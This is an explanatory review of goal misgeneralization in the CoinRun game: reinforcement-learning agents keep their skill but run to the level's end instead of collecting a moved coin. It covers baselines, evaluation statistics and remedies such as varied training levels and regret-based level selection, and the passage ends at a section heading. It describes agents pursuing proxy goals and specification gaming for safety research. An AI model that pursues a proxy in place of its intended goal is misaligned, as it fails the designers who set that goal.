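# Methods for detecting or fixing goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, judged against simple baselines

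## The CoinRun test for a wrongly learned goal

CoinRun is a simple two-dimensional platform game that OpenAI built for machine learning research. A character starts at the left of a level, runs and jumps past obstacles, and finishes by touching a coin. Since 2021, AI safety researchers have used a slightly altered version to study a failure in which a trained program keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. When the coin is no longer in its usual place, the program runs past it. The failure is easy to produce and see, and several groups have tested their remedies in this game.

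The programs, called agents, learn by reinforcement learning. At every time step, the agent receives an observation (in CoinRun, a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels) and picks an action, and the game returns a number, the reward. The policy, here a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward per attempt, but never gives the agent a description of the task.

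Most of the CoinRun agents in this literature train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current state. PPO makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. PPO also limits how far any single update can shift the policy.

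### The game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the agent touches the coin, dies, or uses up 1,000 time steps. A good player needs 50 to 500 steps. A generator builds each level from a single number, so there are practically endless levels and an experimenter can hold some back for testing.

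CoinRun was originally made to test whether agents learn to play or merely memorize levels. When trained on only 100 levels, the better of the two standard networks in the study solved 99% of those levels but 67% of new ones. When trained on 16,000 levels, it solved about 98% of both the training levels and new ones. With enough variety in training, agents learn to run, jump and dodge well enough to handle new levels.

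A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) made CoinRun the first of 16 procedurally generated games in the Procgen suite. The obstacles in this version are stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms that kill. By default, the coin is always at the far right.

### Moving the coin

The altered version comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which first circulated in 2021. They barely changed the game for training. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and collecting it gave the only reward, worth 10. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on moved-coin levels, where the coin was at a random place the character could reach.

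In a level like one pictured in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022), the character starts at the left and meets a crate and a green monster after about twenty steps. If this is a training level, the agent clears the crate, dodges the monster and continues to the wall at the right-hand end, where it touches the coin. The game then gives a reward of 10 and the level ends.

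If the coin is moved to the middle of the level, a little beyond the monster, and nothing else changes, the agent still gets past the crate and the monster as well as before. But it usually runs past the coin to the wall, where there is nothing to collect. Its reward is 0 unless the coin happened to lie in its path. This happens often enough that any score on this test has to account for it.

The result does not depend on PPO. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in ten separate training runs, using a different algorithm (V-MPO) and a network with memory. Their agents also ran to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin.

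### A lost skill or a wrong goal

An agent can also score 0 on a moved-coin level by falling into the first chasm. That would be a capability failure, because the agent's skill did not carry over to the new conditions. Langosco and colleagues saw a different failure, which they call goal misgeneralization ("objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of their paper). In this failure, a trained agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The intended goal is what the reward was meant to teach, which here is getting the coin. Going right is a proxy goal, which coincides with the intended goal in training but can differ from it when the coin is moved.

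Langosco and colleagues classify an agent that dies or gets stuck as a capability failure, and one that misses the coin but reaches the end of the level as a case of goal misgeneralization. They count these outcomes because CoinRun has no negative rewards, so both failures can earn 0 and only the agent's route distinguishes them.

In other settings, goal misgeneralization and capability failure also differ in score. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order and has learned to do so by following an expert partner. When its observations are flipped upside down, the agent gets stuck. When its partner visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still follows, collects penalties, and scores far below an agent that does nothing. The usual reason for worrying more about goal misgeneralization is that a competent agent can do more damage than a helpless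 one.

### Two reward functions

The definition becomes sharper with two reward functions. Write R(s, a, s′) for the reward an agent receives when it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. For CoinRun:

- R, the intended goal, pays 10 if the agent touches the coin in s′, and 0 otherwise.
- R′, the proxy goal, pays 10 if the agent reaches the right-hand end of the level in s′, and 0 otherwise.

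Let J(π, R) be the average total reward of a policy π under R. On the training levels the coin is at the right-hand end, so R and R′ give the same reward and J(π, R) = J(π, R′) for every policy, ignoring the step or so between the coin and the wall. On the moved-coin levels the two averages can differ, and goal misgeneralization is the case where J(π, R′) stays high while J(π, R) drops.

One difficulty remains. Almost any behaviour maximizes some reward function, including the behaviour of an agent that stands still, so the definition needs a way to say that the agent really is acting towards a goal. Langosco and colleagues borrow one from earlier work by Orseau and others. They compare two explanations of a path τ through the environment. Under the first, an agent with some goal produced the path; under the second, a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule that maps observations to actions with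 no goal behind it. Each explanation is an average over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward on the test levels is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

They tested the criterion on a small grid, using scripted walkers instead of trained agents. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 to being goal-directed for a walker that headed to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. So the criterion works in a world small enough to enumerate. They concede that the sums soon become intractable in larger worlds, and that a sensible weighting over goals is hard to write down. In CoinRun, counting outcomes is still the practical criterion.

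Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning roughly that a little further tuning would be enough for it to do so. An agent that runs right expertly but would have to learn climbing from scratch to reach a coin on a high ledge has misgeneralized its goal under the first definition, but lacks a skill under the second. For CoinRun the difference between the definitions is probably small, because reaching a coin in mid-level takes the same running and jumping as reaching the end.

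### Why the training rewards leave the goal open

R and R′ give the same reward on every training level, so the agent would receive the same rewards whether the designer wanted it to get the coin or to finish the level. No learning algorithm can tell from those rewards alone which goal the designer had in mind. Adding more levels of the same kind does not help. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 training levels, enough for the agent to become robustly skilled, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every one.

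Whether an agent has learned the wrong goal therefore depends on the designer's intention as much as on the agent. If the designer had wanted the character to reach the end wall, the same agent would count as a success, and one that stopped for coins in mid-level would count as a failure.

This also distinguishes the problem from a badly written reward. Shah and colleagues use "specification gaming" for cases where the feedback is incorrect, so the agent scores well in a way the designer dislikes. In CoinRun the feedback is correct but incomplete, and the agent scores badly by the designer's own measure.

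Their simplest example uses no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by fitting three weights, for cost, number of stops and night travel, to a few of her past choices. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the weights 1, −5 and 2 fit those choices just as well. An assistant that learns the second set favors expensive night flights, and from the next list of flights it books the one Alice would like least.

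### Why "go right" tends to win

Agents learn the same goal in run after run, so if the rewards do not determine which of the two goals they learn, the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm must. Inductive bias is their tendency to reach some solutions before others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents learn to be simpler than the intended goal, or denser, meaning that they guide the agent more often. They did not test whether either property causes the result in CoinRun.

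There is good reason to think that going right is simpler to learn than going for the coin, though. A network that goes for the coin must pick out a small object against changing backgrounds and steer towards it, while one that goes right can favour the same few actions at almost every step. Cobbe and colleagues set a trivial score for each Procgen game by training a policy with its observations masked. For CoinRun, that score was 5 out of 10. The policy could not see the coin, so it presumably earned those points by running and jumping to the right.

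The agent's view is also centred on the character, so on a long level the far end is out of view for much of the run. Until it appears, going right is also the correct move for an agent that seeks the coin. The coin can affect the agent's choices only in the last stretch, where it is exactly where the agent was already heading.

The evidence on density comes from another game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys, and rewarded them only for opening chests. When the proportions were reversed, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, including many they could never use. Agents encounter keys more often than rewards, and in training, picking up keys had always led to reward. Similarly, a CoinRun agent is rewarded only once, for reaching the coin at the end of a run that can take hundreds of steps, but it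 can make progress to the right at nearly every step.

Which proxy an agent will follow is nonetheless hard to predict in detail. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. They trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond, some on two goals in succession, and then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. Of all the shapes and colours, crosses attracted the agents most and black, the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least.

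Brown and Young also fitted a small model of how such preferences form, which suggests a mechanism that would apply to CoinRun. Each feature of a goal has a saliency, and training raises the value of every feature present at the moment of reward, with the more salient ones rising faster. Learning stops once their combined value is high enough. In the simplest form of the model, two features that always occur together split the value in proportion to the squares of their saliencies. If "right-hand end" were three times as salient as "coin", it would get nine tenths of the value and the coin would get one tenth.

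The CoinRun numbers in that example are invented. Brown and Young tested only mazes, with one network design and one training run per agent. They also placed objects at random, so agents couldn't rely on position instead of appearance, as they can in CoinRun. Within those limits, the model did well, identifying the object the agent preferred in 88% of the pairs with a clear favourite.

They also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. If a preference for going right persists in the same way, correcting a trained agent will be harder than training a new one properly.

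### Two tasks for a remedy

A method can either detect the problem or make the agent pursue the intended goal. Detection means noticing that the training rewards fit more than one goal, or that the agent has reached a level where those goals lead to different behavior.

A method that detects goal misgeneralization doesn't necessarily fix it, and vice versa. A detector might flag every moved-coin level without indicating whether the agent should head for the coin or the wall, and Shah and colleagues point out that after detecting the problem, one still has to work out how to change or retrain the model. Conversely, moving the coin in some of the training levels can teach the agent to go for it without any detection during play. One proposal that Shah and colleagues discuss combines the two tasks by keeping several learned functions that all fit the training data and having a person decide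 when their outputs differ.

Detection can begin with the training levels alone, because whether a second goal fits those levels depends only on the levels. Choosing between the goals requires something more, such as a level with the coin elsewhere, an answer from a person, an expert who takes over the controls, or an assumption about which goals designers usually have in mind.

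## Chance scores, ceilings and what each method may see

An agent that ignores the coin and runs right still touches it on many moved-coin levels. It has to pass the coin's horizontal position to reach the end, and it runs into the coin if the coin is on the ground or at the height of a jump. Collecting the coin on 60% of levels therefore means little without the chance score, which is how often a policy that ignores the coin touches it by accident.

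### Two estimates of the chance score

Langosco and colleagues estimated the chance score with an invisible coin. The coin stays in the level but doesn't appear in the image, so the policy can't respond to it and touches it only by chance. Shah and colleagues ran the same check on their own trained agents and found that the average reward was nearly identical with the coin visible and invisible, which suggests that these agents got their coins by bumping into them on the way to the end of the level.

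In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) scripted a policy that needs no training and picks at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It got the coin on 55.50% of moved-coin levels. A standard PPO agent, trained the way Langosco and colleagues trained theirs, got it on 59.13%.

The invisible-coin estimate should usually be higher than the random-policy estimate, because a trained agent gets further through the level. It clears most monsters and chasms, so it passes nearly every place where a coin might be. A random policy often dies early or gets stuck behind a crate, so it never comes near the coins further right. The height of the path also matters, since the random policy jumps anywhere and a trained agent jumps mostly where an obstacle requires it, but this effect could go either way.

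Armstrong and colleagues explain the 3.63-point difference between their two policies in much the same way, saying that the trained agent has probably learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. When they watched it play one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. They note that their figures differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, and that an author of the earlier paper confirmed the difference in baselines.

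Hiding the coin is a better test of whether an agent seeks it than comparing the agent with the scripted policy, because it holds the agent's skill fixed. An agent can beat the scripted policy by dodging alone, though the scripted policy is easy for anyone to reproduce in a few lines of code. A tester can also hide the coin from a retrained agent. If its score falls sharply, the agent was using the sight of the coin. If its score stays the same, its gain over the old agent came from something else, such as fewer deaths.

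Neither figure applies to a test that places its coins differently, because a coin on the main path is easier to hit by accident than one on a side ledge. Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin from there until it landed on something solid, whereas Langosco and colleagues used any accessible location. The Procgen paper's trivial score of 5 out of 10 is not a substitute either, because it comes from levels with the coin at the far right, where a blind policy has to survive the whole level to earn anything.

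### Whether the standard agent ignored the coin completely

Langosco and colleagues found that their standard agent misgeneralized less often than the invisible-coin baseline, so seeing the coin changed its behaviour on at least some levels.

The count of misgeneralized levels falls if the agent picks up more coins, but it also falls if an unfamiliar picture makes the agent hesitate, get stuck or die before it reaches the end. A lower count therefore does not show that the agent was trying to get the coin. Shah and colleagues measured nearly identical rewards, which suggests that any attraction to the coin is weak, though their agents used a different algorithm and network. Both results fit an agent that gets most of its coins by accident.

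The results of testing a remedy should include both the chance score, which is what an agent indifferent to the coin would get, and the standard agent's score, which is the starting point for measuring the remedy's effect.

### Two measures of success

Armstrong and colleagues report the share of levels on which the agent gets the coin, while Langosco and colleagues report the share on which it misses the coin and reaches the end. The two shares do not add up to 100%, because the agent can also die or get stuck before doing either.

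Suppose an agent gets the coin on 60% of moved-coin levels, misses it and reaches the end on 30%, and dies or gets stuck on 10%. A remedy then makes the agent timid, so that it still gets the coin on 60% of levels but reaches the end without it on only 15% and dies or gets stuck on 25%. The remedy has halved goal misgeneralization by the measure Langosco and colleagues use, but has had no effect by the one Armstrong and colleagues use. Coin share can also mislead, because an agent that gets better at dodging passes and touches more coins, so its share rises even though its goal is unchanged.

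Reporting all three shares on the same moved-coin levels avoids both mistakes. Langosco and colleagues count deaths and stuck agents on the training environments, where the coin is usually at the end. Their two published frequencies therefore come from different levels, and subtracting them from 100% does not give the share of coins collected.

### The share of the gap closed

The ceiling, or upper reference point, is the score of an agent trained with true reward on moved-coin levels, ideally with the same network and number of training steps as the method under test. It is normally below 100%, because even an agent with the right goal sometimes falls into a chasm. A few levels may also be impossible, since Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels in each Procgen game are solvable but do not guarantee that all are.

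With both reference points, one can state how far a method has moved from chance towards the ceiling:

share of the gap closed = (method − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

The share of the gap between chance and the ceiling that a method closes depends on where the ceiling is. In an invented example, chance is 60% and the method scores 70%. If the ceiling is 90%, the method has closed 10 of 30 points, or 33% of the gap. If the ceiling is 75%, it has closed 10 of 15 points, or 67%.

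The share of the gap closed also depends on the chance score. With the ceiling at 90% and the method at 70%, lowering the chance score from 60% to 55% raises the share from 33% to 43%. Using the scripted policy as the lower reference will therefore usually give a higher share than using the invisible coin. The formula also works with miss rates, as long as all three numbers are miss rates. If the miss rate is 35% for chance, 20% for the method and 5% for the ceiling, the method has closed half the gap.

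Cobbe and colleagues had already rescaled every Procgen score this way before averaging over games, but for CoinRun their upper constant is the maximum possible reward of 10 rather than a trained agent's score. Shah and colleagues had used the same ratio for an agent that harvests trees in a small grid world, with a random policy's score at the bottom of the scale and the score of a policy that always goes for trees at the top.

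Other policies can, however, score higher than the trained agent used as the ceiling. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an expert with PPO on moved-coin levels. They then trained further policies on those levels to choose, at each step, between the expert's action and that of a standard agent. These combinations scored higher than the expert alone, so a share above 100% is not necessarily an error. The share cannot be calculated if nobody has trained a ceiling agent. Armstrong and colleagues compare four policies, none of them trained with true reward on moved-coin levels, so the 71.70% they measured for their method ACE can be compared with the chance score below it but not with a ceiling.

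### Sampling error and differences between training runs

A test on a finite number of levels gives an estimate. If the agent's true success rate is p and the tester draws n levels independently, the standard error of the measured share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.6, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 levels and 0.2 points for 50,000. The true rate will lie within two standard errors of the measured rate about 95% of the time.

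The standard error is larger for a difference between two policies. With 1,000 separate levels each and success rates near 60%, it is about 2.2 points, so a three-point gain could easily be luck. With 50,000 levels each, it is about 0.3 points. If Armstrong and colleagues tested their scripted policy on as many levels as their trained agents, the 3.63-point difference between it and the standard agent is nearly twelve standard errors, too large to be explained by luck in the draw of levels.

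Testing both policies on the same levels usually reduces the error, and this is easy in CoinRun because each level is generated from a single number. Only levels where one policy succeeds and the other fails then affect the comparison. If the policies disagree on 20% of 1,000 levels, the standard error of a small difference is about 1.4 percentage points instead of 2.2.

The gap-closed formula divides by the distance between chance and ceiling, so a narrow gap makes a small gain look large and also magnifies errors in the scores. Suppose the three scores in the example above each come from 1,000 separate levels. With the ceiling at 90%, the 33% estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With the ceiling at 75%, the 67% estimate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

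All of these figures are for a fixed trained agent, so they leave out variation between training runs. Runs start from different random weights and can produce agents with somewhat different preferences. Testing one agent on more levels measures that agent more precisely, but it doesn't show what the method would produce in another run.

Suppose success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. Testing one agent on 50,000 levels then estimates the method's average success rate with a standard error of about 5 points, nearly all of it from the choice of run. Testing ten agents on 1,000 levels each reduces the error to about 1.7 points, with a fifth as many test levels in total. Shah and colleagues also used ten training runs with 1,000 episodes each. Cobbe and colleagues report means and standard deviations over three or four runs in their Procgen experiments.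 Armstrong and colleagues report one score for each agent and no spread between runs.

Computing time is one likely reason for the small numbers of training runs. A single run of 200 million steps took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on a graphics processor, while testing a finished agent takes much less. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) calculates error bars by repeatedly drawing 256 episodes from 1,600 at each setting of the penalty for asking for help. These error bars capture variation between episodes but not between training runs, because all the episodes come from the same trained policy.

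### The information behind a score

Two methods with the same score may have used very different information. All the methods below start with the training levels and their rewards, which fit both goals equally well. The table lists the extra information each family of methods receives and, for a fair comparison, a simple baseline that receives the same information.

| Family of methods | What it gets in addition | Fair rival | What to state beside the score |
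|---|---|---|---|
| Changed training levels | Reward on some levels with the coin elsewhere | Plain PPO on the same supply of levels, for as many steps | Share of levels with a moved coin |
| Unlabelled levels | Pictures or play from moved-coin levels, without reward | The standard agent after equal extra practice there, with "go right" as its reward | Number of levels and steps |
| Human answers | A person's choice between possible goals or outcomes | The same number of answers, about pictures picked at random | Number of answers and what the person saw |
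| Expert trained on the test levels | The expert's action whenever the agent asks | The same expert, asked at random equally often | Ask-for-help rate |

An experiment in a maze game shows how to compare methods that change the training levels while giving each the same information. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents to find cheese that is usually in one corner, and adds levels where the cheese lies elsewhere within a square around that corner. Plain training takes levels as the generator supplies them, while the selective methods use the same generator but can return more often to levels that distinguish finding the cheese from going to the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze at test time, plain training scored low for every size of square, and the selective methods did better in some cases. Selection is a credible reason for the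 difference, since both had access to the same kinds of levels. A comparison with agents that had never seen displaced cheese would not have separated the effect of selection from the effect of the levels themselves.

The effect of extra practice on unlabelled levels can also be mistaken for a change of goal. An agent that trains on levels where the coin has been moved may get better at surviving there, and it will then touch more coins whatever its goal is. A baseline agent rewarded for going right on the same levels gets the same practice without the new goal. If the method still beats that baseline, this is much better evidence that it identified the coin as the goal.

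A few human answers can provide a lot of information. If a method has narrowed the possibilities to two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the wall, a single answer is enough to choose between them, while choosing at random would pick the coin half the time. The method's contribution is then the pair of candidates and the question it asks the person. Asking the same number of questions about randomly chosen pictures tests whether the method's question was a good one. Most pictures from training levels would be useless for telling the two candidates apart, because they show the coin and the wall together.

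An agent that can ask an expert for help gets information about the intended goal during play. Trinh and colleagues do not train their standard agent on moved-coin levels, and they set its thresholds for asking from its behaviour on training levels. But the expert was trained to find moved coins, and an agent that always asks plays as the expert does. The agent's score therefore has to be compared with that of a simple rule that asks equally often, either at random or starting after a fixed delay.

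Danesh and colleagues formally define what a method may use. While learning when to ask the expert for help, it may use the trained agent and its training tasks, but it has no access to the expert or the test tasks until the test begins. They train a separate policy with access to both the expert and the test tasks as an upper reference, and do not count it as a solution. One of the methods they compare asks for help with a fixed probability at each step.

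Test information can also enter through the choice of settings, including which version of an agent to keep from a training run. Shah and colleagues kept the version from each run with the highest mean reward in periodic evaluations. If those evaluations used moved-coin levels, this rule would favour any version that happened to go for the coin, even if the training method had no tendency to produce such agents. Reward on training levels adds no information about which goal was meant.

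Danesh and colleagues choose among rules for when to ask for help by simulating the test on training tasks. The trained agent acts as the expert, and a weaker agent, trained on fewer tasks, acts as the one that needs help. To decide how weak this agent should be, they still need the trained agent's average score on the test tasks. They consider this a minimal assumption, but a method tuned only on training levels does not have this information.

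## Moving the coin in some training levels

The most direct remedy is to change the training levels so that seeking the coin and running to the wall no longer earn the same rewards. If the coin is sometimes away from the wall, an agent that always runs to the wall misses some rewards, and the training algorithm can use that difference to favor coin-seeking. Two groups have done this successfully in CoinRun without changing the algorithm. However, the designer must know that the coin's position matters, build levels in which it varies, and reward the agent correctly in those levels.

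### The procedure

The designer chooses a feature to vary (here the coin's position), the range of values it may take, and the share of training levels in which it departs from the default. The designer can set the range and share separately, so the coin might appear anywhere in 2% of the levels, or vary in every level but stay in the last fifth of the course. The designer then trains a new agent from scratch, with the same algorithm, network and number of steps as the standard agent, and tests it on unseen levels with the coin anywhere. Shah and colleagues kept training and test levels separate by using the generator's first 99,999,999 levels for training and later ones for testing. Testing the new agent on ordinary levels as well would show whether the change has reduced its skill.

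Suppose the agent has learned to run right partway through training, and its critic predicts about 9 points from the start of a typical level. On a level with a moved coin, the agent runs past the coin, reaches the wall and scores 0. This is far below the critic's prediction, so PPO makes the actions that led there less likely. On another such level, the agent happens to hit the coin and gets 10 points, so PPO makes those actions more likely. Over many levels, going for the coin when it comes into view earns more reward than running on.

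Missing the coin also takes up a lot of training time, because the level doesn't end when the agent reaches the wall and the agent stays there until the 1,000-step limit. If a success takes 200 steps, one miss produces as much training data as five successes, so moved-coin levels influence training more than their share of the levels suggests.

### Two experiments in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, each with the coin randomly placed in a different share of the training levels. Agents trained with random placement in just 2% of levels missed the coin and ran to the end much less often than the standard agent did. Larger shares reduced the misses further.

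Two percent of the usual 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, which still gives the agent a lot of experience with randomly placed coins. If attempts average 250 steps, the agent makes 800,000 attempts in its 200 million training steps, about 16,000 of them on those levels. The researchers tried no share between zero and 2%, so the smallest share that would help in CoinRun is unknown. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the study of selective training in mazes, describes the 2% result as preventing goal misgeneralization. That slightly overstates the result, because larger shares reduced the misses further, which means some misses remained at 2%.

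The random coins in training also followed the same placement rule as the coins in the test. The agent therefore saw the test conditions in one training level out of fifty, whereas in the other experiments with Langosco and colleagues' games it never saw them before the test. The result shows how few training levels need randomly placed coins, but not whether an agent can generalize to coin positions that never appeared in training.

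Shah and colleagues tested this in their replication by varying the range of coin positions. They drew the coin's horizontal position at random between a chosen starting point and the end of the level, in steps of 10% of the level's length. Unlike agents trained with the coin only at the end, those trained with coins in the rightmost 20% learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, even in the first four fifths, where they had never seen one. The accompanying *coinrun videos* page shows randomly selected episodes in which the agent trained on the wider range gets the coin and still dodges monsters and obstacles.

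Langosco and colleagues moved the coin across the full range of positions in a small share of levels, while Shah and colleagues moved it within a narrow range in most levels, because steps of 10% leave only three positions in the last fifth (80%, 90% and 100%) and two of them are away from the end. Neither group varied both range and share, so it remains unknown whether moving the coin within the last fifth of the level in 2% of levels would be enough. The two experiments also used different algorithms and networks. Training agents on a grid of both settings would help find the smallest sufficient change.

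### A maze in which the location proxy persisted

A similar change worked much less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner, increasing the region's size from 1 to 16. They tested each agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, since going to the exact corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

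A slightly different proxy would explain it, in which the mouse goes to the upper right and then looks for cheese nearby. Enlarging the region makes the exact corner a poor guide, but this rule still collects all the cheese in training as long as the cheese is always in the region. The mouse has a reason to drop the rule only when the region covers so much of the maze that going to the upper right first is a long detour.

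The same kind of rule fits the training levels in Shah and colleagues' experiment, where an agent could run to the last fifth of the level and only then look for the coin. But that rule is hard to follow in CoinRun because the agent's view is centred on the character, so a coin four fifths of the way along can look much like one near the start. A network with memory could count its steps, but good runs vary widely in length. Learning to take the coin whenever it appears is easier. By contrast, when an agent sees a whole maze, a place in the picture always corresponds to the same place in the maze.

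This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by adding a progress bar to the CoinRun picture and repeating the training with coins in the last fifth of the level. If the agent then ignored coins in the first four fifths, the centred view would probably explain the original success.

### Why average reward can neglect rare levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mathematically analyses a separate difficulty, the share of varied levels. Standard training optimizes a policy's average reward over the training levels. If levels that separate the goals are rare, a policy that fails on all of them can still have nearly the best possible average.

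For example, suppose the coin is in a random place in 1% of the levels, and score each level 1 if the agent gets the coin and 0 if it does not. An agent that seeks the coin and never dies averages 1. An agent that runs right gets every coin at the end of a level and, by accident, 60% of the others:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.996

The difference is 0.004. If training stops anywhere within 0.005 of the best average, it can end with either agent.

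The general theorem has the same form. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the goals, and let ε be how far the average reward may fall short of the best possible when training stops, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy meets this training threshold but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in the new conditions. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

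The proposed alternative is to train against regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best that any policy could do on the same level. Write J(π, R, θ) for the average total reward of policy π on level θ under the intended goal R. Then

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of J(π′, R, θ) − J(π, R, θ)

In the example, the agent that runs right has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and on moved-coin levels where it hits the coin by accident. Its regret is 1 on the moved-coin levels where it misses. It misses on 40% of moved-coin levels, which are 1% of all levels, so this happens on 4 levels in every 1,000. If a program picks out these high-regret levels until they make up half of the training, the agent that runs right averages a reward of 0.5 and the coin-seeker still averages 1. The difference between them grows from 0.004 to 0.5. Once the agent learns to get those coins, its regret on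 those levels falls and the program picks others.

This procedure uses minimax expected regret as its objective, which means it seeks the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels that is worst for it. If the agent can see the whole level, a policy within ε of that minimum is also within ε of the best possible average reward on any other mix of the same levels. This is because the minimum is in principle zero, and a policy's regret on any mix cannot exceed its regret on its worst mix. CoinRun agents often can't see the whole level, so even the best policy may not know where the coin is, and some regret is unavoidable. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on how this unavoidable regret differs between mixes.

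Picking the levels on which the agent scores worst, rather than those with the highest regret, favours unsolvable levels. If a wall seals off the cheese, every policy scores 0, so the level has the lowest possible score but no regret. When the researchers selected for low scores in one of their mazes, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the selection in most settings, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels. The resulting agents played badly even on ordinary levels.

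### Results in three grid worlds

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used three small grid worlds instead of CoinRun. The researchers modelled these on the other games of Langosco and colleagues. In each, a mouse sees the whole 13-by-13 maze and moves through it one square at a time. The share of training levels that separated the goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as reference points. The researchers judged the agents mainly by their scores on levels that separate the goals, and also tested them on ordinary levels to check that they had kept their skill.

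| Task | Usual training level | Level that separates the goals | Share at which plain training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, plainly trained agents still did well on the usual levels but pursued the proxy goal on the others. They went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use.

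The selective methods keep a store of 4,096 levels and train only on those. Prioritized level replay draws new levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps the ones with the highest estimates. ACCEL also edits stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited copies if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits never turned a usual level into one that separates the goals, so ACCEL could only make more of these rare levels by editing ones it had already found.

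Both methods need an estimate of the best possible score on a level. The practical estimate is the highest score the agent has ever reached there. The researchers also tried using the exact best score, which they computed by solving each level with a path-finding algorithm. For Keys and Chests, this meant checking 21,600 possible collection orders per level.

In Cheese in the Corner, plain training needed 10% of the levels to separate the goals. Every selective method succeeded with 1%, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with exact best scores did well in all three tasks at every share of such levels above zero, down to 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.

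However, ACCEL did worse than plain training in Keys and Chests when it used the practical estimate. In the levels that separate the goals, chests are scarce and the agent seldom gets a high score by chance. ACCEL therefore underestimates the best possible score and the regret, so it passes over the levels the agent most needs.

The same problem could arise in CoinRun. If an agent has never touched the coin on a level, its highest score there is 0, so its estimated regret is also 0 and the level looks unsolvable. Levels where the agent occasionally gets the coin would have high estimated regret. An agent that runs right touches more than half of moved coins by accident, so it might well get the coin occasionally on many of the other levels too. The selection would be most likely to miss levels with the coin on a high side ledge. Calculating regret exactly would require a program that can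 solve platform levels.

Selection also takes more computing time, about 80 minutes per run in the two cheese tasks compared with about 40 for plain training, because the selective methods play extra levels to estimate regret. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained the plain method for longer in Cheese on a Dish. When 0.1% of the levels separated the goals, plain training gradually stopped misgeneralizing as it continued past its usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most selective methods had done after 200 million. Extra computing time therefore does not explain the selective methods' advantage in that task, though these results come from three training runs per setting.

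The share a designer needs also depends on how conspicuous the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the observation normally shows the dish in six layers and the cheese in one. When the researchers showed the dish in only one layer too, even plain training was fairly robust with small shares. Adding layers made plain training much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish.

A difference in how conspicuous the proxies are may also help explain why 2% had such a large effect in CoinRun when plain training in Cheese in the Corner needed about 10%. The size of the lost reward does not explain it, because the maze agent has more to gain from changing its goal. A mouse that walks a dozen squares to the corner passes through only about a tenth of the 127 or so open squares, so it misses most displaced cheese, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs right misses fewer than half of the moved coins.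 Accidental successes may be part of the answer, because they give the CoinRun agent many examples of earning reward from a coin far from the wall. The comparison is loose, however, since "much less often" in CoinRun is a lower standard than success in the mazes.

### Knowing what to vary

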